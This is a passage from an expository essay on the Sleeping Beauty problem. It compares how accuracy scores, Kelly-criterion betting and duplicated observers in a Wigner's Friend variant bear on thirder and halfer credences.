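$$(1-x)^2+2x^2.$$

The slope is $-2(1-x)+4x$, which is zero at $x=1/3$. If we average the penalties within each world, she wants to minimise $(1-x)^2+x^2$, which is lowest at $x=1/2$.

| Credence in heads | Expected total penalty | Expected average penalty |
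|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

Briggs shows that, for any number of worlds and wakings, minimising the total leads to the thirder's rule and minimising the average leads to the halfer's. So Beauty has to choose between the total and the average before she can use the score.

Briggs argues that how an agent should count accuracy across wakings depends on the agent's decision theory. Holding an accurate belief at one waking doesn't cause the agent to hold one at another, so a causal decision theorist should count each waking in full. For an evidential decision theorist, being accurate now is decisive evidence of being equally accurate at the other waking. If she also counted each waking in full, Briggs says, she would gain by reporting credences that are too high for worlds with many wakings. But we can call those credences too high only if we already know which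 ones are correct, and the score was supposed to be how we found that out.

Suppose the experimenter charges Beauty her penalty as a fine each time she wakes. A causal thirder minimises the fine she expects now by reporting 1/3, and a causal halfer does so by reporting 1/2. Since each expects to do best by reporting her own credence, the fine gives neither a reason to change it. An evidential halfer counts the fines at both wakings, so she reports 1/3 although she believes 1/2. An evidential thirder also counts both and reports 1/5. On Sunday, all four would agree to report 1/3, because the same person pays all the fines.

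Someone who only wants to be right still has to decide whether holding a mistaken belief on two mornings is worse than holding it on one. With duplicates, a copy who cares only whether her own belief is accurate has no more reason to add the other copy's penalty than to add the other copy's money, even though two people are mistaken and it is natural to count two mistakes.

Another scoring rule would not help. In an exchange on samshap's page, someone points out that the logarithmic score also gives probabilities that depend on how one combines the utilities. This score is the logarithm of the credence one gave to what actually happened, so higher is better. Adding it over wakings gives $\ln x+2\ln(1-x)$, which is highest at $x=1/3$. Averaging it within each world gives $\ln x+\ln(1-x)$, which is highest at $x=1/2$.

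### Stakes that multiply wealth

The bets so far involved fixed sums, and every dollar mattered equally. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, rejects both assumptions. Beauty's bets come one after another, and what she can stake on Tuesday depends on Monday's result, so he has her stake a fraction of her wealth each time, without ever learning how much she has.

On Sunday, Beauty stakes a fraction $a$ of her wealth on tails at even odds, and at each waking she stakes a fraction $b$ in the same way. The bets multiply her wealth by $(1-a)(1-b)$ after heads and by $(1+a)(1+b)^2$ after tails. To maximize her expected wealth, she should stake everything every time. She then finishes with nothing after heads and eight times her starting wealth after tails, an average of four times. If she kept repeating the experiment, she would eventually lose everything.

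Abramowitz's Beauty instead follows the Kelly criterion, which maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth. About half of a long series of experiments will follow each result, so she maximises

$$\tfrac12\big[\ln(1-a)+\ln(1-b)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\ln(1+a)+2\ln(1+b)\big].$$

The best choice is to stake nothing on Sunday and a third of her wealth on tails at each waking. Her wealth shrinks to 2/3 of its original value after heads and grows to 16/9 of it after tails, so it compounds at about 9 percent per experiment.

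When a thirder wakes, she gives tails a credence of 2/3 and maximises $\tfrac13\ln(1-b)+\tfrac23\ln(1+b)$ for her current bet, so she also stakes a third. Her formula is the Sunday formula, with $a=0$, divided by 3/2, the expected number of wakings. Logarithms turn the repeated multiplications into a sum with one term for each waking, so in logarithms this is one of Conitzer's additive games.

Abramowitz proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that would make her wealth grow in the long run can't fall for a Dutch book. The following example shows how a halfer who judges each bet separately can fall for one. Suppose she starts with $900. On Sunday, she takes a bet that doubles her wealth if the coin lands tails and cuts it by a third if it lands heads. At each waking, she takes a bet that raises her wealth by half if the coin landed heads and cuts it by a third if it landed tails. After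 heads, she goes from $900 to $600 and back to $900. After tails, she goes to $1,800, then $1,200, then $800. With slight changes to the bets, she loses in both cases.

This halfer, however, ignores the bet at her other waking. If she expected to make the same bet at both wakings and counted them together, she would also stake a third. An evidential thirder would stake 60 percent of her wealth, which would then grow by only about 1 percent per experiment. So the Kelly criterion favours the same two pairings as before.

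It is also less independent of the accuracy scores than it looks. Staking a third of one's wealth on tails at even odds is equivalent to putting a third on heads and two thirds on tails, with the winning part doubled. If $x$ is the fraction on heads, the logarithm of Beauty's wealth changes by $\ln x$ after heads and $2\ln(1-x)$ after tails, plus amounts that don't depend on $x$. Maximising the expected change is therefore the same as maximising her expected total logarithmic score. Abramowitz can justify using the total because Tuesday's bet multiplies the wealth Beauty has left after Monday's.

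Duplicates may each have their own money. Suppose that one person wakes after heads and two after tails, each with the same wealth as the original. Each stakes a fraction $b$ of that wealth on tails only once, so nobody's wealth is multiplied by $(1+b)^2$. If we add the logarithms of the copies' wealth, the best stake is still a third. If we average the logarithms within each world, the best stake is zero.

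Repeating the experiment on everyone who comes out of it, as Finney did in his family tree, doesn't settle which average to use, because the result depends on whose money we track. After many rounds, most of the people alive will remember tails about two thirds of the time, because tails creates more people. If everyone stakes a third of their money on tails each round, a typical member of this population gets about 6 percent richer per round. But the original from the first round sees tails only about half of the time, so the same stakes make him about 6 percent poorer per round.

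Both figures describe long-run growth, one for a typical member of the final population and the other for a particular line of survivors. A person can use the Kelly criterion to make her wealth grow if she knows which future bankroll is hers. A copy deciding how to bet doesn't know which of the two kinds of long-run growth to treat as her own.

### Winners counted per copy

People can also face the same coin with different numbers of duplicates. Jones and Müller (2024) use such a case in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* to argue that part of a puzzle in quantum physics doesn't depend on quantum theory. In the puzzle, observers can't reconcile their accounts of an experiment.

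Freya and Wigner go to sleep, and a machine makes many copies of the pair, one pair per laboratory. Someone tosses a fair coin in each laboratory. If it lands heads, Freya's copy is duplicated again but Wigner's is not. Everyone then wakes up, and a bookie offers to sell each person a 66-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the coin in their laboratory landed heads.

With 1,000 laboratories, we can expect the coin to land heads in about 500 of them. If everyone buys a ticket, the results are roughly these:

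| | Copies who gain 34 cents | Copies who lose 66 cents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freya | 1,000 | 500 | +$10 |
| Wigner | 500 | 500 | −$160 |

Jones and Müller conclude that Freya should buy and Wigner should not. Under Elga's principle of indifference, Freya is equally likely to be any of her 1,500 copies, so her credence in heads is 2/3, while Wigner's is 1/2. Freya and Wigner disagree about the coin in their own laboratory even though they have the same information about the experiment.

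To extend this to a single laboratory, Jones and Müller assume that a copy should not change her predictions when she learns which laboratory she is in, since all the laboratories follow the same procedure. Freya then still gives heads a probability of 2/3 when there is only one laboratory. They prove that this assumption and the principle of indifference are together inconsistent with requiring people who have the same theory and the same knowledge to share each other's near-certainties. For example, if heads produced a million Freyas, she would be almost sure of heads, while Wigner would know this and still give heads a probability of 1/2.

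A halfer can accept the figures for 1,000 laboratories and still deny that they apply to one laboratory. With that many coins, the number of Freyas is almost the same however the coins land, so SIA and SSA both give heads a probability of about 2/3. With one laboratory, the number of Freyas depends on a single toss, and SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2.

Freya and Wigner cannot both expect to profit by betting with each other if both know how the bets are offered. Suppose Wigner charges 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 after heads, which is more than it is worth at his credence and less than it is worth at Freya's. If he sells one to every Freya, he makes 60 cents after tails but loses 80 cents on two tickets after heads, so he loses 10 cents on average. If he sells only one ticket, choosing a Freya at random if there are two, he makes 10 cents on average. But a Freya who knows this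 and receives the offer should lower her credence in heads from 2/3 to 1/2, since only one of the two Freyas receives it after heads. The ticket is then worth only 50 cents to her, so she refuses it.

So their different credences don't make a bet profitable for both sides. Any money the Freyas gain as a group comes from Wigner. The number of winning Freyas affects how much he pays, but it doesn't follow that any one of them was a random draw from the winners and losers. Jones and Müller themselves say that classical physics gives Freya no probability for what she will see after duplication, and that an outside observer can't find one by repeating the experiment. The principle of indifference is a further assumption.

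Conitzer looked for a decision that would reveal Beauty's beliefs without these complications. He imagined a Beauty who receives chocolate as soon as she chooses and doesn't care about any other day. If Left gives three chocolates after heads and Right gives two after tails, a thirder expects 1 from Left and 4/3 from Right, so she presses Right. A halfer expects 1.5 from Left and 1 from Right, so she presses Left. Each does what is best by her own beliefs, and there are no total winnings at the end of the week to prove either of them wrong. Conitzer suspected that such a case might offer little more insight than asking Beauty directly for her credence.

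Selfish copies are in this position even when the prize is money. Each keeps what she wins and none is trying to increase the total, so adding up their winnings doesn't show that they chose badly.
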